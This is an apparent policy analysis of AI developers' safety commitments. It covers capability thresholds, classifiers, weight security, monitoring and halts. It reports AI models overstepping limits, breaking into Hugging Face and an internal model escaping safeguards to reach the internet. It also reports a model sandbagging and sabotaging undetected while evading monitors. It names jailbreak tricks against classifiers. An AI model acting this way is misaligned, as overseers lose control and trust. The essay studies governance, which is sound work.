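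Forecasts of the growth rate have needed more correction. METR (2026) estimated in January that time horizons had doubled every 6.5 months over the whole period it covers, but every 4.3 months since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that update, put recent growth at tenfold a year, up from about threefold, and predicted that it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months still means tenfold growth a year, so growth had not slowed by November.

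If capabilities start growing faster, a buffer based on the old growth rate will be too small. gentic.news reports that AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber capabilities from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. With delays of 7.75 months, a developer using the old estimate would have set its alarm at 51 percent of the dangerous level. At the new rate, that alarm gives only about four and a half months' warning. To cover the full delay, the alarm should have been set at 32 percent. A policy that fixes an alarm level in advance should therefore specify when to recalculate it.

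Forecasts of a particular ability are the least reliable. Researchers had predicted that by the end of the decade, models would not need to write out any reasoning to do tasks that take people 30 minutes. This ability matters for safety because monitors read a model's written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra then scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the researchers' 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. With so many near-perfect scores, the curve used for the estimate fit poorly, and the researchers needed longer tasks. A general trend is a reasonable basis for choosing the buffer, but it is little help in predicting which ability will come next.

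### Models in use before release

Even with a good forecast, the time to prepare can run out before a model is released. A model that speeds up AI research, or that might act against its developer's intentions, can cause harm as soon as staff begin to use it. At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework therefore requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

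Outside tests tend to come late in this process. AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model about a week later. The test could inform the release but not OpenAI's first uses of the model, which came earlier. METR publishes a time horizon only after a model is public, sometimes long after, and skips some models. If a company uses each model internally for three months before release, its staff have models about 1.8 times as capable as the ones on METR's chart. A government relying on the chart would have to set its warning level correspondingly lower.

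The developer can recover some of this time by testing during training and before most employees get access. Anthropic's early rule about fourfold increases led to testing during training. But an unfinished model hasn't had all its post-training, so the test may underestimate what the finished model can do. Testing can also be dangerous, since the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation. If a model might be dangerous in this way, the developer has to isolate it securely before testing whether it needs isolation.

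### Trials that take longer than a model generation

The most realistic evidence often takes the longest to gather. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by about eleven weeks, and Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by two and a half months. An eight-week laboratory trial, including time to recruit people and analyse the results, will usually end after the next model has come out. If a trial takes six months in total, ability on METR's scale will have grown about threefold by the time it ends. A developer that waited for such trials before acting would have to set its warning threshold at 8 percent of the dangerous level.

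Building a test also takes time. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. At the current doubling time, ability grows by a factor of about 2.6 in five months, so a test that is just hard enough when work begins will be too easy when it is ready. Test designers therefore also have to forecast how capable models will be by then.

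A slow trial can still be worth running if the developer uses it to interpret faster tests. Suppose a trial finds that a model that scores 60 on a quick biology test gives novices little help. A newer model that also scores 60 is then probably safe in this respect, while one that scores 80 is outside the range the trial covered. The developer can make this comparison in days. The comparison is valid only if the quick test measures whatever held the novices back, which the trial can help to check. It also stops working once models get nearly every question right.

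### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

Some indicators can be met only after the change they measure. For example, the lagging indicator for Critical self-improvement in OpenAI's framework requires several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. At that pace, a generational improvement such as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 might take four weeks.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, argues that the lagging indicator comes far too late. If "several months" means six, research at five times the normal pace would make two and a half years of progress in that time. Including the speed-up to that pace brings the total to roughly three years. If each generation of models took four weeks, OpenAI would have gone through about six generations before it had to halt. With three months instead of six, that number would halve, and the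 framework doesn't specify how many months "several" is.

The problem looks worse under the safety-buffer formula, because the growth rate itself rises. Greenblatt put the 2024 doubling time at about 185 days. At five times that pace, ability would double every 37 days, and a company with 7.75 months of delays would need an alarm at about 1 percent of the dangerous level, which is too low to be useful. For this danger, the warning has to come before research accelerates, or the response has to be almost immediate.

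One reason to require a sustained change is that a single model that arrives early may be a one-time gain, and halting a company's work over it would be a costly mistake. Evidence of this kind accumulates slowly. For example, METR's study of Anthropic covered about a year of faster progress, and METR still found no decisive evidence about the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Requiring a shorter period of change would give earlier warning but cause more false alarms.

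OpenAI also has an earlier warning level, called High. A model reaches it if its effect, relative to 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. According to the framework, the company must by then have made significant progress on the safety and security work that the Critical level will require. A buffer should work this way, but the only safeguard the framework requires at High in this category is security controls, so OpenAI could meet the formal requirement without having made that progress.

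OpenAI's leading indicator, an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist, could in principle give early warning, but the post objects that OpenAI names no test for it and that such an agent would come too late. It adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category in GPT-5.5's system card without an outside evaluator. It proposes instead that an independent body call a halt when METR's time horizon passes two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference.

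Two months of work is about 330 hours, or three doublings from GPT-6 Astra's level. If the trend continues, models will get there in the autumn of 2027. Because the response is a halt, the alarm could be set as late as about 235 hours, some two months before that. A threshold in hours is much more definite than OpenAI's wording, but it rests mostly on tasks that a computer can check. In METR's November tests, models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model might therefore pass the two-month line while still lacking the judgement to direct research, and the halt would come early. Using a lower horizon to trigger outside review and preparation of the Critical safeguards would make such a mistake much less disruptive.

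## Whether an adequate response exists

An early alarm achieves nothing unless the developer has an adequate response to it. Most policies rely on some mix of filtering misuse, protecting the model's weights, monitoring the model, halting work on it and keeping its weights private. Whether a response is feasible comes down to five questions:

- Does anyone know how to do it?
- Can the developer have it ready before the danger arrives?
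- Can the developer do it alone, without governments or competitors?
- Can anyone check that it works well enough?
- If it fails, can the developer still undo the situation?

The table gives rough answers for late 2026.

| Response | Known? | Ready in time? | Possible alone? | Checkable? | Reversible if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | Yes | If work starts early | For its own models | Partly | Partly |
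| Protecting weights from criminals | Yes | If work starts early | Yes | Partly | No |
| Protecting weights from a state's top-priority operation | No | No | No | Hardly | No |
| Monitoring during development | Yes, with weaknesses | Within weeks | Yes | Partly | Depends on what the model did |
| Halting | Yes | At once | For its own models | Mostly from inside | Partly |
| Restricting a model after publishing its weights | No | No | No | No | No |

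### Filters against misuse

The first defence against misuse is to train the model to refuse. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to extract forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, 20 attempts would give an 83 percent chance of at least one success. The comparison may also overstate Astra's advantage, because OpenAI's fixed sets of such prompts came from attacker models instructed to beat earlier models, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

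Developers therefore add classifiers, separate programs that read the conversation and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes two generations of them. Anthropic writes a "constitution" that lists what the model may help with, such as college chemistry homework, and what it may not, such as making chemical weapons. It then uses the constitution to generate artificial examples for training the classifier. The first generation cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86 to 4.4 percent. It also added 23.7 percent to computing costs and made the model refuse an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests.

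That system checked prompts and replies separately, and testers learned to exploit this. They scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and told the model to reassemble them, or had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" in its answer. These tricks also made the model less competent. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two of them on Claude Opus 4, and its score on hard science questions fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find tricks that weaken the model less.

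Anthropic's answer was an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with the prompt. This was harder to fool but cost about 50 percent more than the first generation. Anthropic then made it cheaper by checking in two stages. A small classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the traffic, to a better one. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the model already computes as it writes. If ψ is the list of those numbers at some point in the text, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

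σ(*W*·ψ + *b*),

where training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. During training, Anthropic averages the result over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't make a whole conversation look harmful.

Anthropic paid people to attack each version. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

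| Version | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost relative to the first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.28 |
| Two stages with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | Under 0.04 |

The final version costs much less to run than the original, adding about 1 percent to computing costs. It refused about one exchange in 2,000 in a month of real traffic, compared with one in 260 for the original. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker. The 893,000 attempts against the two versions combined produced 14 high-risk attacks. If the versions were equally robust, the final one would still have had at most one of the 14 about 15 percent of the time. The test questions and bounties also changed between versions.

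No tester found a universal jailbreak (one method that works on most or all of the forbidden questions) for the final version. The bounty hunters also found none that answered every question in full for the plain two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends on who does the testing and for how long.

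Outside testers have had more success. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, although experts now need longer to find them for some models and kinds of request. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in spring 2026, AISI's testers found one that got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on every malicious query OpenAI supplied. Finding it took about six hours, according to Digital Today.

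So filters can work against people with limited skill and patience, but nobody has shown that they can stop a determined expert team. AISI attributes most of the variation between systems to how much effort companies put in, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This suggests that many companies could do better with existing methods. A developer can fix a filter after someone breaks it, but can't take back the answers the attacker already has.

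Filters block more legitimate work when they have to cover more subjects. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the same protections across a wider range of uses for a model that can replace scarce weapons experts. Work on new pathogens overlaps more with ordinary research than recipes for known weapons do, so a filter for it will probably refuse more requests from scientists. The 0.05 percent refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to the rate at higher thresholds.

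### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters. In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for weights, each defined by the attackers it would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
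| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

SL5 differs from SL4 mainly in how much the attacker will spend on one target. An intelligence agency that badly wants a particular model can recruit employees, tamper with equipment before delivery and use software flaws it has kept in reserve. A company can't investigate its staff and suppliers the way a government can, and it has to keep the weights on many chips for the model to be useful. According to Anthropic, RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and expected it to require help from the national security community.

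In its current policy, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace weapons experts or dramatically speed up AI research. For AI research, the recommendation also covers insiders, up to the chief executive, who could otherwise misuse a model or remove its safeguards. Anthropic promises less in its own plan, which is to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025 for the weapons threshold, and to complete ambitious "moonshot" security projects for the AI research threshold.

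Anthropic bases the necessary level of security on the strongest attackers that haven't joined a credible, enforced safety agreement. If the leading states all joined one, companies wouldn't need to protect their model weights from those states. Diplomacy could therefore remove a security requirement that is impossible to meet, but a single company can't bring about such an agreement.

Models that are better at hacking also make these levels harder to reach. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardened test network at little cost, though the network had no active defenders. A criminal group with such a model might attack with skill that once required a state, so a company would need stronger protection just to stay at SL3. Defenders can use the same models, and OpenAI expects AI to do most security work soon, but nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

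A company can hire people to attack its systems, but they won't have a state's budget or its willingness to bribe and threaten. Theft of the model's weights can also go unnoticed, because the originals stay in place. Even if the company discovers the theft, no filter or later security upgrade will affect the stolen copy.

### Monitoring models in development

Filters on a public service don't prevent a model from causing harm during training. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test. If so, the company already had an adequate response but hadn't applied it to the test.

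In OpenAI's new monitoring system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the work.

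A serious violation could therefore continue for about an hour after the monitor first detects it. That is short compared with the median of 15 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra needed to break into AISI's network, but a model could steal a password or delete files in minutes. The same delay will also become less acceptable as models work faster. Some actions need an automatic block instead of a human decision.

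OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) of the work it monitors. With a fixed budget, the company can do about 17 percent less of that work. The overhead is a smaller share of the company's total computing. For example, if the monitored work were 30 percent of the total, monitoring would add 6 percent. This overhead is substantial but feasible, and OpenAI now also monitors outside customers' use of Astra with tools.

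Checking that the monitors work is harder than paying for them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. In stress tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, Astra could underperform on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. In other tests, Astra respected restrictions more reliably than Sol. For instance, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, and Astra never did.

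These two findings are less reassuring together than separately. If Astra had bad intentions, the monitors might miss them, so OpenAI relies more on evidence that Astra has none. That evidence comes from tests that Astra may recognise as tests. OpenAI accepts that monitoring can't replace good alignment and wants ways to check alignment that don't depend on written reasoning.

### What a halt stops

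A halt is the usual fallback when a safeguard isn't ready, since it requires no new technology and can take effect immediately. But a company can halt a model's release, its training, its use by staff or the storage of its weights, and each of these halts protects against a different danger. If a company cancels a release but keeps training, it protects the public from misuse, but the danger of theft or sabotage may keep growing.

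OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a halt to "further development" when a model reaches the Critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might be at that level and applied the halt selectively. It had already suspended some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face incident. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, while smaller runs continued, partly to test the safeguards. Workloads that didn't meet the new security requirements had to stop until they did.

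A selective halt makes sense because engineers often need to run a model to find out whether they can control it. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its more secure systems first. But "further development" has no clear meaning once some training is allowed to continue, so an outsider can't tell from the phrase how much the company has to stop.

The framework is also unclear about when work may resume. Read literally, OpenAI's Critical rows end the halt once the company has "specified" adequate safeguards and security controls, which it could do by writing a document. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so specifying them probably isn't enough. OpenAI followed the stricter reading when it restarted the large run on August 28, after putting its new requirements in place. But the company wrote those requirements itself and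 judged whether it had met them.

A developer that halts still has the model it has already trained. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace advises against storing a dangerous model without adequate security. A developer without that security would have to delete the weights, including the checkpoints (copies saved during training). It would lose a very expensive asset, and it could still rebuild the model if it kept the code, data and know-how. OpenAI instead encrypted Astra's checkpoints, restricted access to them and added alignment tests that later versions had to pass before staff could use those versions. That is a reasonable choice if the security is good enough, but a thief who got in during the halt could still have taken a dangerous model.

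A company can stop only its own work. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation hasn't yet arisen. The argument is also weaker for dangers inside the company, such as a model that might sabotage its developer's systems, because stopping the model removes that danger whatever competitors do.

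### Why nobody can recall published weights

Once people run their own copies of a model, the developer can no longer monitor or ban them, withdraw the model or stop them from undoing its safeguards. AISI therefore describes the risk from publishing a dangerous model as persistent and irreversible. Running their own copies also lets users keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on it not to change.

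In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On tests of separate skills, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated attacks with many steps, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers its result on simulated attacks less certain because it used only a few of them. It also probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to maximise their performance. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

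These gaps limit how long a closed developer's filter can restrict access to a capability. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, one with similar hacking skills would appear between January and April 2027, without OpenAI's safeguards. The wait could be longer, because AISI's measurements don't show whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made from April 2026 onwards. The measurements also cover only hacking, so the gap in biology could be different.

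Filters on closed models are useful if defenders use the few months of delay to fix software with the help of the stronger closed models. The delay is less valuable against biological weapons, since nobody can develop and stockpile a vaccine for an unknown disease that quickly.

A capability trigger for an open model has to work before release. Karnofsky suggests committing not to publish the weights of any model with a given dangerous ability, though he notes that some risks may justify securing a private model's weights but not giving up an open release. A developer could also remove dangerous material from the training data. This is difficult because the developer has to find all of that material before an expensive training run, and removing it may make the model worse at legitimate chemistry and biology.

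The remaining responses make the world less vulnerable instead of controlling the model. Companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders, and software makers can fix flaws faster. In its framework, OpenAI promises to contribute to pandemic preparedness if a model reaches the Critical level in biology. Such measures work against open, stolen and foreign models. However, no AI company can put them in place alone, and they may take years, so starting when a model reaches the threshold would be too late.

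### Why triggers favour missing safeguards

Karnofsky reserves tripwires for dangers that are hard to mitigate. He gives three examples of hard mitigations: reliably stopping users from getting dangerous help, making weights very difficult to steal, and ensuring that a model won't seek power against its developers' wishes. When he wrote in December 2024, the first was an open problem, and nobody knew how or when the third would become reliable. Triggers chosen this way will therefore mostly concern dangers that may have no adequate response.

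This changes what people agree to when they sign an if-then commitment. Let *B* be the harm that safeguards or a halt would avert, *C* the cost of the safeguards, *H* the cost of a halt, and *s* the chance that the safeguards are ready when they are needed. With a perfect and free test, the commitment is worth having when

*B* > *sC* + (1 − *s*)*H*.

Suppose again that *B* is ten times *C*, and that a long halt would cost twenty times *C*. The commitment is then worth having only if the safeguards have more than about a 53 percent chance of being ready. If the chance is lower, someone who accepts the safeguards could still reasonably reject the commitment, because it would too often lead to a halt. The figures are invented, but they show how two people can agree on the danger and the value of the safeguards and still disagree about the commitment.

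Anthropic dealt with this uncertainty in its first policy by postponing the decision. The policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, with levels 2 and 3 described in detail and level 4 and above left largely undefined. The company hoped to learn more before it needed the higher levels. It also expected that some of the later safeguards would be difficult or impossible for it to build alone, and hoped governments would be ready to help by then.

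By February 2026, Anthropic had concluded that governments were acting slowly and that it might be unable to meet the higher requirements without collective action. It decided that defining the higher levels to make compliance easy would defeat their purpose. Instead, it separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic still gives no highly specific detail about future safeguards. It recommends that developers of dangerous models make a "strong argument" that the risk is low, but concedes that companies may disagree about what counts as one.

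OpenAI left the same gap in its Critical rows, which call for a halt but don't specify the safeguards that would end it. This is stricter than Anthropic's approach, since development must stop while the safeguards remain unspecified. But OpenAI would then write the standard with a valuable model already on hold, which gives it a strong reason to choose requirements it can meet quickly.

A company can specify the result its safeguards must achieve without choosing the method. For example, it could require that a red team with a stated budget and amount of time fail to extract dangerous help, or that monitors catch a stated share of deliberate sabotage. Outsiders would then know in advance what counted as success, and engineers would be free to invent better safeguards. Vagueness about the method is reasonable because a detailed list of safeguards from 2023 would have been written for chatbots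 and might have omitted the isolation and monitoring that agents now need.

### Whether a commitment helps to build the safeguard

Defenders of these commitments reply that companies should name safeguards that don't exist yet, because a company that has promised not to release a model without a safeguard has to hire people and spend money to build it. In terms of the formula, signing the commitment raises *s*. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function" and says its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers for level 3. Karnofsky's primer quotes the company as saying it greatly increased hiring in security and related teams to be ready in time.

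Anthropic's classifiers are the best evidence for this reply. The company needed strong protection against biological misuse, built it, and then made it far cheaper to run. The commitment probably wasn't the only cause, since any company would want cheaper filters that annoy fewer customers, but it set a deadline that commercial interest alone might not have.

Conditions were also favourable for meeting level 3, because Anthropic had described it in detail, could do the work alone, and could measure progress with red teams. Level 4 is undefined, so it can't focus anyone's work in the same way. RAND defined SL5 in 2024, but no company had achieved it by February 2026, when Anthropic was still citing it as an example of what it couldn't do alone. The pressure may have had some effect, since Anthropic has now planned security research that might help, but that research is not itself a safeguard.

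Pressure can also lead a company to weaken the requirement instead of meeting it. Anthropic now says it will try to avoid lowering its safety goals simply because it can't achieve them, but it calls them public goals rather than hard commitments. It does promise to delay development if it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

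The forcing effect is weakest when someone else has to supply the safeguard. Anthropic's promise not to release a model puts pressure on Anthropic's engineers, but very little on an intelligence agency whose help it needs or on a competitor that publishes its weights. For such safeguards, a policy would have to name the outside party and require the company to seek its agreement well before a model reaches the threshold. If there were no agreement when the threshold was reached, the company would know that its only option was to halt.

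## Whether the response will be carried out

A company that reaches a threshold without the safeguards it needs may decide not to halt. The same company usually runs the tests, interprets them, chooses the response and bears its cost. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about risk and deployment, and they can also propose changes to the policy, subject to board approval. Even a company that intends to keep its promise has to consider what its competitors would do during a halt.

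### Why competitors may all continue

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model past a dangerous threshold and no adequate safeguards. If only one continues, it gains a lead worth 5 and the other loses 5. Each developer that continues also raises the chance of a catastrophe, which lowers both developers' expected payoffs by 3. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B halts | B continues |
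|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 0, 0 | −8, 2 |
| **A continues** | 2, −8 | −6, −6 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 2 if it continues, and the same is true for B. So both continue and end up with −6, although both would prefer that neither continued. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to AI companies after the Hugging Face break-in.

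The outcome would change if each developer expected harm of more than 5 to itself from its own decision to continue. It would then halt whatever the other did. Such an expectation is most plausible for dangers inside the company, such as a model that might sabotage its developer. A penalty of more than 2 for continuing would have the same effect.

The outcome could also change if a lead were worth less. Suppose getting ahead is worth only 2, while falling behind is still worth −5. A would then halt if B halted, because A would get −1 by continuing alone, but A would continue if B continued. Both halting and both continuing are now stable, and which one happens depends on whether the developers trust each other. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A promise to halt if others do is believable here, but in the original table each developer would be tempted to break it.

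Repetition can help even in the original table. Suppose the developers face the same choice every month, and each will resume work for good once it catches the other cheating. A cheater gains 2 a month for *n* months, until the other notices, and then gets −6 a month. If δ is the weight a developer gives to next month's payoff relative to this month's, neither cheats when

δⁿ > 1/4.

The halt survives if each developer would catch the other cheating within 13 months when δ is 0.9, or within three months when δ is 0.7. Cheating may be hard to catch, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, as Anthropic argued in June 2026 (quoted in Quartz, 2026). The formula also assumes that a lead is worth the same every month. If a few months of secret work could bring a decisive lead, it would be too late by the time the other developer carried out its threat to resume.

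### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's policy is the best-documented case of a company reconsidering a promise to halt. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under this version, if a model needed level 3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would first try interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or storing the weights on an isolated network. If those failed, it would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until level 3 security was in place.

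The policy had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version was much broader: Anthropic might lower the safeguards it had promised if even one other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

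This clause was in a footnote, and many people took the promise to be binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get that impression. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. Other critics argue that the original commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

### The change of February 2026

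On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed from its scaling policy the language that implied it would pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason. The old policy aimed to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable whatever other developers did, but society cares about the total risk from all developers.

The payoff table shows only that a developer that halts alone harms itself. Anthropic also claims that the least careful developers would then set the pace. This matters only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and every developer has a reason to believe that it is the more careful one.

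The table summarises Anthropic's own plan and its recommendations for the industry, as they stood in the July 2026 version.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as today's | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
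| Replace scarce experts in new weapons | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups |
| Sabotage important systems if misaligned | Report on the model's abilities, its tendencies and how Anthropic monitors it | Make a strong argument that models won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Carry out security research, log AI development, test alignment and publish reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, thieves, insiders and the models themselves |

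Nothing in the middle column is a halt, but Anthropic makes two conditional promises to delay a model that reaches the AI research threshold. The first applies while Anthropic has a clear lead. The second applies if every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then match their safeguards and delay its model until it had done so. The second promise would work well in an assurance game.

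Neither promise covers what may be the most likely case, in which several companies have similar models and at least one of them has weak safeguards. Anthropic would have no clear lead, and its competitors wouldn't all be safe. It could go ahead partly on the grounds of marginal risk, the argument that its own models add little to the danger that others already pose. It would have to publish a report that compares it with competitors, describes the benefits of continuing, and explains what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, would both have to approve the report.

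### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it. Later that month, it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. In May, it changed the threshold for new weapons, which Mowshowitz criticised as making the threshold harder to reach.

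The July revision had mixed effects on openness. Anthropic now has to disclose when it redacts a public risk report, but it shares the full version with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

It also changed the AI research threshold again. Anthropic decided that a model that greatly speeds up research wouldn't count if other factors, such as a shortage of chips, slowed research by the same amount, because overall progress wouldn't be speeding up. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement, and the policy also counts a doubling of the pace that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet observed. But the timing was awkward, because METR thought the early-warning threshold had plausibly been crossed by the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the revision took effect.

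### When it is expensive to declare a crossing

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also said it made the February change because it had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, which could give the public a misleading picture of the risk. Reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Suppose a company believes that its model has probably crossed a threshold. Let *H* be the cost of the required response, *q* the chance that outsiders will discover a crossing the company hasn't declared, and *R* the cost to the company if they do. If it considers only its own interests, it declares the crossing when

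*qR* > *H*.

If the response is a halt and *R* is twice its cost, *q* has to exceed 50 percent. If the response is a report that costs a twentieth as much, *q* only has to exceed 2.5 percent for the same *R*. Ambiguous tests make the problem worse, because outsiders can rarely prove that a model has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's decisions in 2026 fit this argument, though they don't prove it. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds, while admitting that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold.

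On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the remaining research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, according to the system card dated the day before, Mythos 5.2 did not meet that threshold. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, because the system card was about a single model, while the statement to investors was about where the company's research is going. Mowshowitz was more critical, using the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here" for his discussion of the system card's conclusion.

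Under the 2025 policy, a dramatic acceleration of AI research would have required at least security against theft by states. The new policy called for research projects, monitoring and reviewed reports instead. Anthropic therefore declared that it had crossed the threshold after the required response had become much less demanding. But it was also about to sell shares to the public, and a company that misleads investors can face heavy penalties. The risk of those penalties may have influenced the declaration more than the change in policy did.

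A less burdensome response makes a company more likely to admit that it has reached a threshold, but it protects people less. Companies can avoid some of this trade-off by letting someone else decide whether they have reached it. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers models past the AI research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public version. The reviewers give their opinion, but Anthropic makes the decision.

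### How much the old promise was worth

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first because the promise to pause had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. They also thought an actual pause would have been a credible warning that might have prompted governments and other companies to act. They doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk would prompt the same reaction if Anthropic released the model anyway.

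They became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to claim its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They also argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation.

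Their conclusion is reasonable if the old promise had almost no chance of causing a halt. But companies have since shown they will sometimes stop work. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January, and said no security incident had prompted the decision.

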